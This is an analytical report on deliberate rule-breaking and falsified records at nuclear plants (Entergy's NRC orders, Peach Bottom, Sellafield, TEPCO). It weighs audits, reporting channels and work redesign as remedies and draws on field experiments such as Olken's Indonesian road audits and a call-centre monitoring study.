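Between February and December 2016, three nonlicensed operators at Grand Gulf, an Entergy plant in Mississippi, failed to visit all the areas on their rounds and made log entries for the parts they had missed. Nonlicensed operators walk through the plant to check equipment and don't need a personal licence from the NRC. Contractors at Waterford had committed the same violation on fire watches, but the Grand Gulf operators were employees. The Grand Gulf violations began before the NRC issued the Waterford order in April and continued for months afterwards.

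In the other Grand Gulf case, a proctor helped contractors with exam answers between January and September 2015. This created a different type of false record, because a pass didn't prove that the person knew the material.

NRC (2018), the letter that accompanied the resulting order, acknowledges that Entergy itself told the NRC about both cases. The company settled and agreed that the violations were deliberate. In return for Entergy's commitments, the agency issued neither a notice of violation nor a fine.

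The NRC's order *In the Matter of Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc. and Entergy Operations, Inc* (2018) required Entergy to work out within six months why its fleet-wide corrective actions since January 2009 "were not fully successful" in preventing or minimising willful misconduct. Earlier inquiries had mostly started from the latest violation rather than from the failure of past remedies.

The NRC also required Entergy's extent of condition review to assess whether workers in groups doing NRC-regulated work were engaging in willful misconduct, so the review could no longer stop at the wording of procedures. The agency said it would consider leniency for related violations that came to light because of the order, which gave Entergy less reason to avoid a thorough search.

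Most of the order's other requirements were for prevention. Senior executives had to tell workers at every site what had happened and that the company wouldn't tolerate it. Managers had to repeat the message twice a year until the end of 2019 and through annual training from 2020. An outside firm had to develop an organisational health survey, which every plant would run twice, to find safety culture problems that might lead to misconduct. Such a survey can show managers where to expect violations, but it doesn't detect them.

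Entergy's search soon found more cases, all from before the order. In April 2019 the NRC issued notices over operators at Waterford and River Bend who had skipped parts of their rounds and falsified the logs. In September 2020 it issued another over nonlicensed operators at River Bend who had falsified qualification cards, which record what a trainee has practised and passed. Operators at three plants in the fleet had therefore made false entries about their rounds, and at two of them this was discovered only after the Grand Gulf case.

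Entergy paid no fine for the Waterford rounds because the NRC gave it credit for both identifying and correcting the violations, according to the agency's list of enforcement actions. The possibility of avoiding fines this way gave the company a financial reason to keep looking for violations.

### Integrity audits and confidential reports

NRC inspectors checked Entergy's compliance with the order in January 2019, in January 2020 and between July and December 2021. The NRC's *Grand Gulf Nuclear Station* (2022) reports the last inspection and summarises the other two.

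Entergy finished its causal evaluation in August 2018. The evaluations at headquarters and the affected plants identified eight root and contributing causes in total. The NRC's report doesn't list them or include Entergy's view on whether its earlier remedies had leaned too far towards detection or towards prevention. Besides more training, communications and revised procedures, Entergy introduced integrity audits and a confidential version of its corrective action program. Judging by the orders, it had nothing like these two measures across the fleet before 2018, so it seems to have decided that it was failing to detect too many violations.

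Many departments at each plant carry out the integrity audits on their own records. The audits cover much more than the special checks at Waterford, which covered one task. In 2020, NRC inspectors noticed that Entergy was checking how proctors ran exams but not on-the-job training, in which an experienced operator signs a trainee's qualification card to confirm that she has done a task. Entergy then added completed cards to the audits. An auditor can test a card much like a fire watch log, for example by checking whether both people were at work that day and whether anyone operated the equipment.

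The audits detect violations and have some deterrent effect. In 2021 the inspectors suggested strengthening them by making staff more aware of the results, which should increase deterrence, and by interviewing employees as well as reviewing documents. If a whole department fills in its records the same wrong way, the records will be consistent with one another, and interviews may be the quickest way to learn what people really do.

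The confidential program handles reports of possible wrongdoing, so it is mainly for detection. Early on, the NRC found problems with how quickly and how well Entergy evaluated the reports, and with how plants shared what they learned. Entergy also had no procedure for analyzing trends in the reports or what their volume meant, so it could deal with each case without noticing that the same kind kept recurring.

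The effectiveness reviews were weaker still. In 2020 the inspectors found that Entergy had no effectiveness review in place for two of the eight causes. They also found that the reviews ignored the number and type of new wrongdoing cases that had come in through the confidential program. Two years after the NRC had asked why nine years of corrective action hadn't worked, Entergy was still judging its corrective action without counting the wrongdoing it was supposed to reduce. The number of new cases is an imperfect measure, but without it hardly anything could show that the remedies were failing.

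The timing of the reviews was also a problem. The order called for annual reviews over three years. Entergy did reviews in May 2019, December 2019 and October 2020, and told the NRC in January 2021 that it had finished. The inspectors disagreed, and Entergy completed another review in September 2021. The inspectors accepted the later reviews as adequate.

For the first two inspections, the NRC's team reviewed documents at Entergy's headquarters in Mississippi. The inspectors first went to River Bend and Grand Gulf in 2021 to ask employees what had reached them. This was rather late, given that the violations consisted largely of false paperwork.

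### Did conduct improve?

The NRC concluded in January 2022 that Entergy had become better at both preventing and detecting willful misconduct. It saw fewer cases in more recent periods and ended its inspections under the order.

In the same letter, the NRC described six willful violations that occurred after the order, three at River Bend and three at Grand Gulf, and credited Entergy's new processes with finding them. At River Bend, according to the NRC's *2021 Reactor Actions*, an operator didn't complete his rounds, an exam proctor made an unauthorised copy of an exam, and staff exchanged a key to protected digital equipment without authorisation. Insurance Journal (2021) adds that a senior reactor operator gave the key, which opened a room with cybersecurity equipment, to an employee who wasn't authorised to enter. The NRC proposed a $150,000 fine for the key violation and none for the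 other two at River Bend. At Grand Gulf, a proctor helped engineering students with qualification exams. The agency's list doesn't describe the other two Grand Gulf cases.

At least three of the six therefore repeated the conduct that had led to the 2018 order. One involved incomplete rounds, and two involved exam proctors who broke the rules. All three happened after executives had told every site that the company wouldn't tolerate willful violations.

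The dates don't show an improvement either.

| Violation | Plant | NRC notice | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | River Bend | September 2021 | 37 |
| July 2019 | Grand Gulf | December 2021 | 29 |
| September 2019 | River Bend | September 2021 | 24 |
| March 2020 | River Bend | September 2021 | 18 |
| April 2020 | Grand Gulf | December 2021 | 20 |
| July 2020 | Grand Gulf | December 2021 | 17 |

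One of the violations dates from 2018, two from 2019 and three from the first seven months of 2020. Entergy was extending its audits and improving its confidential program over the same period, so it was probably finding a larger share of violations. For that reason, and because six cases are too few to establish a trend, the increase doesn't show that conduct got worse.

The list ends in July 2020, but the public record would look the same whether violations had stopped then or continued as before. Each of the six violations took at least 17 months to lead to a notice. If somebody had falsified a log in August 2020 and the case had moved as fast as the fastest of the six, the notice would have come out in January 2022, the month of the NRC's letter.

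The NRC's inspectors had better information than this. They reviewed condition reports, samples of completed audits and Entergy's effectiveness reviews, and they spoke to groups of employees. They may have seen a real decline in new cases. But the report gives no counts by year and no estimate of the detection rate, so outsiders can't check the claim.

The evidence that detection improved is stronger than the evidence that prevention did. Before 2018, as far as the record shows, the operators at Waterford and River Bend had falsified their rounds without anyone at Entergy reporting it to the NRC. Afterwards, the company found old and new cases at several plants and in several departments. The best evidence for prevention is that the workforce had become more aware of the rules on willful misconduct, which the inspectors took as a sign of progress. Awareness is a weak measure of prevention,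 since people who deliberately break a rule already know it.

The order is still in force although the inspections have ended, and the NRC singled out the annual training as a continuing duty. The order never mentioned integrity audits, which were Entergy's own idea. The company therefore probably has more freedom to cut back the audits than the training, even though the audits have shown more results.

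### Willful violations after 2022

The clearest later case is at Arkansas Nuclear One, the only one of Entergy's four southern sites not involved in the cases above. A licensed reactor operator there browsed the internet while on watch in the control room. The NRC finished investigating in September 2024 and issued notices to the operator and the company in March 2025. In its notice to the operator, the NRC cited "hundreds" of visits to websites unrelated to work and called the browsing deliberate misconduct. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists the company's violation at Severity Level III and mentions no fine.

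The same kind of violation had occurred at River Bend, a sister plant, in 2010. The NRC's entries don't date the browsing, so some or all of it could have happened before the inspections ended in 2021. Either way, an operator went online without authorisation hundreds of times at a company that had already learned that a control room computer might be less restricted than managers believed. A technical block at every plant would have been a simple way to prevent this, and routine checks of the browsing records a simple way to detect it. Either the Arkansas plant had neither, or they didn't work well enough to stop him early.

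As of May 2024, the NRC's list for Waterford included no violation described as willful after the 2019 notice. The closest to that was in 2021, when a superintendent had contract workers disconnect a protective device and drill through steel reinforcement in a safety-related wall before anyone had approved it. The NRC's page for Grand Gulf has nothing after December 2021, but the agency last updated it in February 2022. No Entergy plant appears in the NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026) as of March 11, 2026. These lists leave out River Bend and much of the period from 2022 to 2024, and they cover only the more serious enforcement actions, so they can't establish that Arkansas was the only case.

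### What one fleet can show

Entergy's record shows that clear training on the rules does not always stop deliberate violations. The company trained its whole workforce in 2010, using a case study on false fire watch entries, but operators at three of its plants later falsified their rounds. The record also shows that a company can find more of a problem by checking whether people did the work than by checking whether the procedures are sound.

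The Entergy case can't show whether the remedies reduced violations, because the number that would have occurred without them is unknown and several other things changed at the same time. The 2018 order covered nine reactors and the final inspection report covered five, so fewer people could break a rule. The NRC took 63 escalated enforcement actions against all its licensees in 2020 and 60 in 2021, both below the five-year average, so a drop at Entergy might have been part of a wider pattern. Companies also tend to take strong measures after an unusually bad spell, and the next few years will often look better even if the measures do nothing.

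Other companies had similar cases. At Turkey Point in Florida, three mechanics willfully falsified records of the inspection and maintenance of a safety-related valve in January 2019. That July, two technicians, a supervisor and a manager willfully hid from the control room that maintenance had been done on the wrong reactor unit. The owner, Florida Power & Light, faced a $150,000 fine, the same as Entergy did at River Bend. A fleet of nine or eleven reactors will have more such cases than a single plant, so Entergy's long list doesn't prove that its staff were less honest than others. Comparing the companies would require knowing how many rounds, exams and inspections each company's staff recorded and what share of them someone checked.

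Even if conduct did improve, the record doesn't show which remedies were responsible, because after 2018 Entergy introduced training, communications, surveys, audits and confidential reporting at all its plants within a short time.

Almost none of the measures in the orders changed the work itself. Entergy told people why rounds matter, watched them and recorded where they went. The orders don't mention shorter routes, more staff or quicker repairs to the equipment that made fire watches necessary, and they don't explain why the seven contractors or the three operators skipped their rounds. So this history is mostly a comparison of persuasion with detection, and it provides little evidence on redesigning the work, which Reason and others would have tried first.

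Entergy could have run a much better test at little extra cost. It could have started the integrity audits at two plants and added the others a year later, which would have given it a comparison group for that year. If the plants still had their door records from 2016 and 2017, it could also have audited random samples of operators' log entries from before and after the 2018 order to see whether the share of false entries fell.

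## Three other nuclear cases: Peach Bottom, Sellafield and TEPCO

Entergy responded to repeated violations mostly with persuasion and checking, and changed little about the work itself. Responses differed in three other cases. At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where control room operators slept on duty, the owner replaced most of the senior managers and reorganised shift work. At Sellafield in England, where workers copied old data instead of measuring nuclear fuel, the official inquiry blamed the design of the task as well as the management. In Japan, where the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had concealed cracks in its reactors, the government changed the inspection system.

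### Peach Bottom before the shutdown

The NRC had been unhappy with Peach Bottom's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, for years before it learned how many operators were sleeping. *Enforcement History* (Gallo, 1987) lists six fines, totaling $485,000, that the agency had proposed or imposed between March 1983 and February 1987.

An early warning at Peach Bottom came on a night shift in June 1985, when an NRC inspector saw the operator at one reactor's control panel sitting with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. According to testimony the agency filed with Gutierrez (1987), *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, the operator said he had only been trying to make the inspector think he was asleep. The NRC asked the company how it would prevent a repeat and took no enforcement action. A year later, its assessors criticised a complacent attitude to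 procedures, and a diagnostic team inspected the plant for about two weeks.

The NRC didn't learn how common the sleeping was until it received a tip on March 24, 1987. It ordered a shutdown a week later. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that for at least five months, control room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or been inattentive in other ways, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) adds that they had played video games and sometimes left the control room area unattended. On at least two occasions, three of the four people running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

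The NRC concluded that the operators had knowingly taken part in activities that broke procedures, but the case was probably a mixture of fatigue and choice. An operator who plays a video game at the controls is deliberately violating a rule, but one who nods off at 4 a.m. after too much overtime isn't, because he didn't choose to fall asleep.

The company paid the earlier fines, so they may have done little to deter the operators. The NRC first proposed fining individual operators in August 1988, when it sought $500 to $1,000 from each of 33 present and former operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

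### Why the reports stopped inside the plant

An operator would normally have reported a sleeping colleague to the shift superintendent. But the NRC found that superintendents had joined in the improper activities, tolerated them and told neither their managers nor the agency. Plant managers discouraged staff from passing problems upward. The quality assurance department, which was supposed to be an independent check, was fragmented, and the company discouraged it from finding fault with management.

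Staff also had a recent example of what could happen to people who spoke up. In February 1987, six weeks before the tip, the NRC fined the company $50,000 for dismissing a worker who had engaged in legally protected activities, a category that includes raising safety concerns.

### From watching the operators to changing the job

The company first used sanctions and detection. On March 27, the vice president for nuclear operations ordered that anyone who appeared to be asleep in the control room be suspended immediately and recommended for dismissal. In April, the company assigned five engineers to watch the operators around the clock for six to eight weeks. The NRC had already posted its own inspectors there day and night, according to the roster in Cowgill (1987), *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List*.

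In a memo filed with Gallo's list, the superintendent who announced the monitors told staff that the basic problem was "the NRC's perception of our casual attitude toward nuclear plant safety". An operator could easily conclude that he needed to look attentive while somebody was watching.

Night-time monitoring also depends on the monitors staying awake. In May 1987, Gutierrez, an NRC lawyer, recorded in a memo a third-hand claim that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector in the control room. The memo doesn't establish whether the claim was true.

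The company sent the NRC a broader plan in August 1987. The agency put it aside because the plan didn't connect the proposed actions to the causes or address the company's failure to find its own problems. The company revised the plan, and in March 1988 its chairman and its president retired.

The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) describes the changes. Of the top 16 line managers at the site, 7 came from outside the company and only 3 from within the Peach Bottom organisation. Management posts increased from 23 to 54. Each of the six crews got a shift manager with an engineering degree, so that someone with authority was present at night. These managers replaced the superintendents who had tolerated the sleeping.

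The company also changed the operators' jobs. It had trained too few replacements, so operators worked long overtime and had little chance of moving to a different job. The company now:

- raised starting pay and recruited people with experience of the Navy's reactors,
- opened jobs away from shift work and looked for ways to help operators earn degrees,
- moved some of the paperwork out of the control room, and
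- had operators help redesign the shift rota, which now moved each crew to later shifts instead of earlier ones.

In March 1989, the NRC added working-hour limits to the plant's licences. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, operators could work no more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period, 24 hours in any 48-hour period and 60 hours in a week.

The round-the-clock monitoring ended once the new crews had finished training and shown they could do the job. Quality inspectors then made random checks on every shift. This order was sensible because the company kept the expensive control only until it had changed the conditions that led to the sleeping.

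Most of the operators kept their licences. The NRC reasoned that they had retrained and been candid, that their knowledge was valuable, and that managers were largely responsible for the climate the operators worked in.

The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a review by Congress's audit office, judged the NRC's restart actions reasonable but found that the agency lacked criteria for restart decisions. The NRC adopted criteria in March 1990.

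It is hard to say which of the changes mattered. Better staffing reduced the temptation to sleep, the new shift managers and random checks raised the chance of getting caught, and the fines and the threat of dismissal raised the penalty. The company also gave the operators a 27-day course intended to change their attitudes.

The evidence at restart was also limited. NRC staff had watched every crew handle simulated emergencies in January 1988, and all of them passed. This showed how well the crews worked together, but crews that do well in a simulator may still fall asleep during a quiet night. The reactors hadn't run for two years, so nobody could yet observe ordinary night shifts at power.

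Some of the changes were also fragile. A memo on a visit by NRC commissioner James Curtiss in March 1989, filed with Stello's paper, notes that four of the six shift managers were due to move to other jobs within ten months. NRC inspectors also worried that the company was concentrating on the operators and perhaps giving other programmes too little attention.

### The guards in 2007

The next big case at Peach Bottom involved security guards. An NRC assessment from 1986–87 had already mentioned overworked guards, one of whom had fallen asleep, according to the *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. As the Union of Concerned Scientists describes them, the 1989 working-hour limits were for operators.

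By 2007, Exelon owned Peach Bottom and the Wackenhut Corporation guarded it. In March, a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the NRC that guards on 12-hour shifts, exhausted by overtime, were taking naps of ten minutes or more. Supervisors checked on them by radio, but guards woke for the calls or colleagues woke them, so an answer did not show that a guard had been awake. The former manager suggested cameras in the guard towers and in the "ready room", where guards off patrol could rest but had to stay awake.

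The NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, later traced what happened to the letter. The writer had asked the NRC not to contact him, and nobody did. An NRC engineer thought the letter was contradictory, because the writer claimed both that guards had seen colleagues asleep in the towers and that guards could sleep there without being seen. The regional office passed the complaint to Exelon but left out the detail about the radio checks and the suggestion to watch the ready room. Exelon reviewed the complaint, and in August the NRC closed it as unsubstantiated.

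Between March and August, while the NRC and Exelon were considering the letter, a guard filmed ten members of one team being inattentive in the ready room on four occasions, during both day and night shifts. A New York television station told the NRC about the video in September. Supervisors couldn't make surprise checks because guards kept the room locked, and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside.

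NRC staff had been sceptical partly because earlier complaints about the guards, including one in 2005 about sleeping in the towers, had not been substantiated. One engineer asked how many times the agency should review the same unsubstantiated claims. The answer depends on how likely the earlier reviews were to detect sleeping guards. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 50% chance that guards are sleeping, and each review has a one in five chance of detecting it if they are. After three independent reviews find nothing, the official should still think there is about a 34% chance that guards are sleeping.

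Interviews were a particularly weak method. The former manager had warned that guards stayed silent when asked because they feared retaliation. Even after the video, none of the ten admitted being inattentive or seeing anyone else inattentive, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2007).

Exelon ended Wackenhut's contract, according to the Daily Record/Sunday News' *Agency missed sleeping guards* (2008). NRC (2007), a letter to a senator, describes a new programme of random, unannounced visits to guard posts at all nuclear plants, including at weekends and at night. These measures punished the contractor and improved detection. They did less about the 12-hour shifts and long inactivity in the ready room. NRC inspectors said Exelon had failed to recognise the effects of both.

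The inspection that followed the video also found a control room violation. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *Control Room Operator Was Reading Novel*, an operator had read a novel on a computer while on duty in July 2007, and another member of staff had seen him doing it. The NRC judged the violation to be of minimal safety significance, partly because he wasn't the primary operator. It was a much smaller problem than the one in 1987.

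### Sellafield: copied measurements

At Sellafield, British Nuclear Fuels Ltd (BNFL) ran a demonstration plant that made fuel pellets from plutonium and uranium oxides. An automated system measured the diameter of every pellet and rejected any that were the wrong size. Workers then remeasured a small sample by hand and entered the results in a computer.

In September 1999, BNFL told the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the UK regulator, that somebody had falsified data from the manual check. Process workers admitted copying earlier data, and BNFL suspended production on September 12 (European Parliament, 2000). The practice had been routine since 1996 and involved four of the five shifts, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet summarising the regulator's February 2000 report.

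Nuclear Engineering International quotes the report's main conclusions. The inspectors blamed "a systematic management failure" and couldn't establish why the workers had done it. They thought poor ergonomic design, the tedium of the job and the ease of manipulating the data logging system had contributed. They considered the fuel safe to use because the automated system had already checked every pellet.

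That last finding may also help explain the falsification, because workers who knew that a machine had already measured every pellet could easily have seen the manual check as pointless. BNFL could have explained the purpose of the manual check, as the NRC later required Entergy to do for its fire watches. But an explanation wouldn't have made the badly designed measuring job easier, and copying a file would still have taken much less effort.

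The two checks measured the same dimension of the same pellets, but the falsification the inspectors confirmed was in the manual one. When a machine measures a pellet and records the result itself, workers have no figures to enter and so can't save effort by making them up. A plant could remove the opportunity to falsify results in the manual check by connecting the gauge directly to a record that workers can't edit. It would then have to control who could change the software or calibrate the gauge, but that group is much smaller than four shifts of workers.

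Copied data are also easy to detect if somebody looks. If each reading can take one of five values with equal probability, the chance that 20 readings in one batch match the corresponding 20 in another by accident is about 1 in 95 trillion. A computer could compare every new batch with all the earlier ones in seconds, which would cost far less than having a supervisor watch every measurement.

BNFL seems to have underestimated the extent of the problem at first. According to an early report in Nuclear Engineering International, BNFL said the falsified data concerned pellets for a later shipment and that fuel already on its way to Japan was unaffected. In May 2000, a minister confirmed to the UK Parliament that four of the affected fuel assemblies were in Japan (Hansard, 2000).

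By December 1999, BNFL had changed its quality control procedures and disciplined those involved, a minister told the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 1999). The inspectors' report then made 15 recommendations. The UK regulator checked BNFL's response by examining records, inspecting the plant and the new procedures, and interviewing staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *BNFL meets safety targets*. The regulator eventually declared all the recommendations complete.

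These methods were better than a review of policies at head office, but the inspectors could only establish that the new arrangements existed and that staff understood them. While production was suspended, BNFL couldn't test whether tired workers on an ordinary shift would measure every pellet in the sample.

### TEPCO: hidden cracks and repeated disclosures

TEPCO's violations involved maintenance staff and managers, and went on for much longer. In one case, inspectors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant found cracks in 1993, 1995 and 1996 in a core shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* acknowledges that the company didn't report the cracks to the government. An English version of the inspection report mentioned signs of cracks, but the Japanese version didn't.

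According to the company's account, as summarised by Modern Power Systems, maintenance staff mainly wanted to finish inspections and restart the reactors on schedule. Once someone had concealed a defect, colleagues felt they had to follow the precedent even if they thought it was wrong. The violations were situational at first, because they came from schedule pressure, and became routine once colleagues copied them.

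An insider told the government in 2000, but the investigation moved slowly. According to a source cited in Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*, the ministry didn't contact General Electric, which had carried out inspections for TEPCO, until November 2001. General Electric's records were valuable because TEPCO had destroyed some of its own copies a year after the inspections. General Electric's records also served as an independent check, much as door records do for a fire watch log.

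Japan's regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), published 29 suspected cases on August 29, 2002. TEPCO judged that 16 of them involved inappropriate conduct. On September 20, TEPCO (2002) reported eight more, all involving pipes that carry cooling water. NISA also found that TEPCO had manipulated airtightness tests at a Fukushima reactor in 1991 and 1992, and planned to shut the reactor down for a year, according to a press report, *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension*.

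Hanaoka's *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation* describes how TEPCO had to stop reactors for fresh inspections, which helped bring its electricity supply close to a crisis in the summer of 2003. In October 2003, Japan introduced a new inspection system that combined closer oversight of companies' own inspections with a rule that let them keep using cracked equipment if an engineering assessment showed it was strong enough. The rule was a preventive measure, because under the old approach an engineer who reported a harmless crack could expect a repair and a long delay, and so had a strong reason not to report it.

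In April 2007, NISA concluded that the new system was working, on the grounds that nobody had reported any illegal falsification of data since it began. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2007), a government advisory body, recorded this conclusion. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because earlier falsifications had taken far longer to surface than the three and a half years the system had been running.

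NISA had good reason to know this. In December 2006, the ministry had ordered TEPCO to review its old data after the company found falsified cooling water figures from the 1980s. According to Dawn, TEPCO then reported nearly 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002. Japan Press Weekly's *Electric power companies report 97 of irregularity cases at N-plant operations* (2007) notes that TEPCO disclosed in March 2007 that a Fukushima reactor had undergone an uncontrolled chain reaction for seven and a half hours in 1978. The company had kept this from the public for 28 years.

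These disclosures showed that the 2002 inquiries had missed a great deal, but the violations dated from before the reforms. A better test of the reforms came ten days before the earthquake of March 11, 2011, when TEPCO reported that it had failed to inspect 33 pieces of equipment at Fukushima Daiichi. Inspectors had not examined one power board for 11 years and had faked records to make cursory checks look thorough, according to Eco-Business' *Power company failed to maintain safety checks*.

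This looks like a recurrence, since TEPCO staff had again falsified inspection records. The 11-year gap began around 2000, so some of the conduct may have predated the reforms, but most of the gap came after them. The inspections were voluntary, so the new system may not have covered them fully. If so, staff had either stopped falsifying the records the government checked most closely or had not been caught doing it, while less closely checked records remained unreliable.

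### Does Kashiwazaki-Kariwa count as a recurrence?

In September 2020, an employee at another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room. Guards who doubted his identity let him through. Japan's present regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, also found that the plant had left faulty intruder detectors without adequate substitutes. In April 2021, the regulator barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there, which prevented the reactors from restarting. It lifted the order in December 2023.

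Borrowing an identity card is a different kind of violation from hiding a crack. The inspection reforms of 2003 weren't designed to stop it, so the case is weak evidence of whether they worked. But a further violation also counts as a recurrence if it has the same cause as the earlier one. The identity card case probably qualifies if the cause in 2002 was a culture in which staff put convenience first and colleagues didn't object, but not if the cause was pressure to restart reactors on time.

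The cultural explanation is too broad, because almost any later violation would count as a recurrence. River Bend's diagnosis of "situational standards" had the same problem. A company should therefore specify in advance which later events would show that its remedy had failed. After 2002, TEPCO could have specified inspection records that don't match the equipment and known defects missing from reports. By that standard, the 2011 disclosure showed that the remedy had failed, but the identity card incident was a separate problem.

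### Comparing the cases

| | Peach Bottom | Sellafield | TEPCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who exposed it | A tip to the NRC in 1987, and a guard's video in 2007 | BNFL | An insider who told the government |
| How long it had lasted | At least five months for the operators | About three years | Up to 25 years |
| Main changes | New managers, more staff, different shifts, random checks | New quality control procedures and discipline | New inspection system and long shutdowns |
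| What came later | Sleeping guards and an operator reading a novel | Not known | Faked inspection records, then a borrowed identity card |
| Years after the first exposure | 20 | Not known | 9 and 18 |

Peach Bottom is the best evidence for changing the work, since the only later control room violation described here was minor. But it also had the harshest sanction, a two-year shutdown, and the guards' case shows that the improvement didn't reach everyone who worked there. TEPCO's staff falsified records even after long shutdowns, so a severe sanction on a company is not enough to prevent recurrence.

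At Peach Bottom and TEPCO, the usual reporting channels failed, and people had to go outside them. Even then, officials twice handled a correct warning slowly or badly, so better detection alone would not have been enough, as was also the case at Waterford.

### Why public cases give a distorted picture

Cases like these become public because controls have failed, often for years, so they aren't a fair sample of workplaces where staff break rules. Suppose workers start skipping rounds at 100 plants. At 80, a supervisor notices within weeks and fixes the problem, and no outsider hears about it. At the other 20, the practice continues for years, until an insider contacts the regulator at 15 plants and an audit finds it at 5. Someone who studied only the 20 public cases would conclude that insiders expose 75% of violations and supervisors none, even though supervisors caught 80% of them.

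The same selection distorts comparisons between remedies. A company that redesigns a task so well that nobody breaks the rule again drops out of the public record, but one that introduces good audits may keep appearing, as Entergy did, because it finds and reports more violations. Case histories can therefore make detection look worse than it is, and they leave out many successes of prevention.

Public cases are still useful for learning how a control failed. The locked ready room kept supervisors from making surprise checks there, and that is true whatever happened at other plants. But to learn how often guards sleep, or which remedy reduces it most, a researcher has to start with a list of plants that includes those without a public scandal.

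The NRC's unannounced visits after 2007 came close to this, because they covered every nuclear plant. If inspectors had chosen the times at random and published the number of visits and the number of inattentive guards they found, the agency could have compared rates of inattention at plants with different shift lengths. The measured rates would still have been too low wherever guards could warn each other by radio that an inspector was coming.

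## Field experiments on monitoring, supervision and work design

A field experiment compares people in a real workplace who work under a new check or routine with similar people who don't, and counts violations the same way in both groups. If staff falsify 20% of entries at sites with audits and 30% at sites without, better detection at the audited sites can't explain the difference, because the same method was used at both. When researchers choose the audited sites by lottery, the two groups should also be alike in most other ways.

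None of the experiments below took place at a nuclear plant. The closest matches are studies of Indonesian road projects and call centres, where people knowingly reported things that hadn't happened. The hospital and factory studies include lapses from forgetting and fatigue as well as deliberate violations, and a study of fines concerns customers rather than staff.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

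*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. An elected team in each village bought the materials, hired workers and accounted for the money, typically about $8,800. A dishonest team could agree with a supplier to overstate the amount of rock on the receipt, or bill the project for labour that villagers had donated. Such a receipt, like a forged fire watch entry, records something that never happened.

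The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken picked subdistricts by lottery, and every study village in them was told before construction began that its project would certainly be audited. The auditors would inspect the accounts and the road, then read out their findings at an open village meeting.

Olken measured theft independently of the auditors' findings by sending engineers unannounced to the roads in both groups of villages. The engineers dug ten sample holes in each road, measured the layers, and used the road's length and width to calculate how much material it contained. Other surveyors asked about prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Because some sand always blows off the truck, his team also built four short test roads with known amounts of material to measure normal losses.

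In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of reported spending on the road's main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with it. When Olken added culverts, retaining walls and other small structures, the gap was 9.1 percentage points. Overall, he estimates that promising an audit reduced missing spending by about eight points, or 30%. The result for the road alone is less certain. When he compares only villages from similar areas, it shrinks to 4.8 points, which could be chance, partly because that comparison drops many villages. The gap including the other structures stays at nine points.

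The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce corruption. Auditors visited some villages during construction and the rest only after engineers had measured the road, and Olken found no difference between the two groups. In the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, he judged that the savings more than justified the cost of the audits.

About a fifth of the money still went missing in villages where an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but mostly in the paperwork. In 38% the village hadn't followed the tendering procedure, and 17% had insufficient receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The chance of a penalty, which the deterrence formula depends on, was therefore much lower than the 100% chance of an audit. The audits had most effect where the village head faced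 re-election within two years and so had more to lose. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% in those villages.

If an employer's audit checks only whether a fire watch log is properly filled in, its findings will resemble the Indonesian paperwork findings, which embarrassed officials without proving anything. Comparing the log with badge records gives firmer evidence, so it should be a stronger deterrent for the same number of entries checked.

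The audits also led project officials to give more jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't examine. Olken reads this as suggestive evidence that officials replaced one form of corruption with another, which criminologists call displacement, although relatives might also have been more reliable workers. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) applies the same idea to the electronic devices that record truck drivers' hours. A plant that checks fire watch logs closely should therefore also monitor some records that nobody has been checking.

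Each road was a single project, so the experiment offers no evidence on what officials would have done once the audits stopped.

### False pledges and pay at call centres

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied employees who telephoned people to ask for charitable donations. The employees' pay depended partly on how many pledges they recorded, so they could gain by inventing pledges. The company checked by calling back a sample of the supposed donors.

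For the experiment, the company kept checking pledges but varied how many of the false ones it reported back to each site. Where it reported few, employees would have seen little sign that anyone was catching cheats. The researchers still had the full results of the checks, so they could see whether cheating rose when staff thought monitoring had slackened. This solves the problem of the misleading recorded count, because the researchers' count did not depend on how many false pledges the company reported to the sites.

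A significant fraction of employees cheated more when the checks appeared lighter, as the deterrence model predicts, but a substantial proportion didn't react. Employees who thought the company treated them badly were more likely to take advantage of the lighter checks. These results fit the idea that people differ in how reluctant they are to cheat, and that this depends partly on how they feel about their employer. It's less clear that kinder treatment would have reduced cheating, because the company didn't treat employees well or badly at random, and people inclined to cheat may also be inclined to think badly of their employer.

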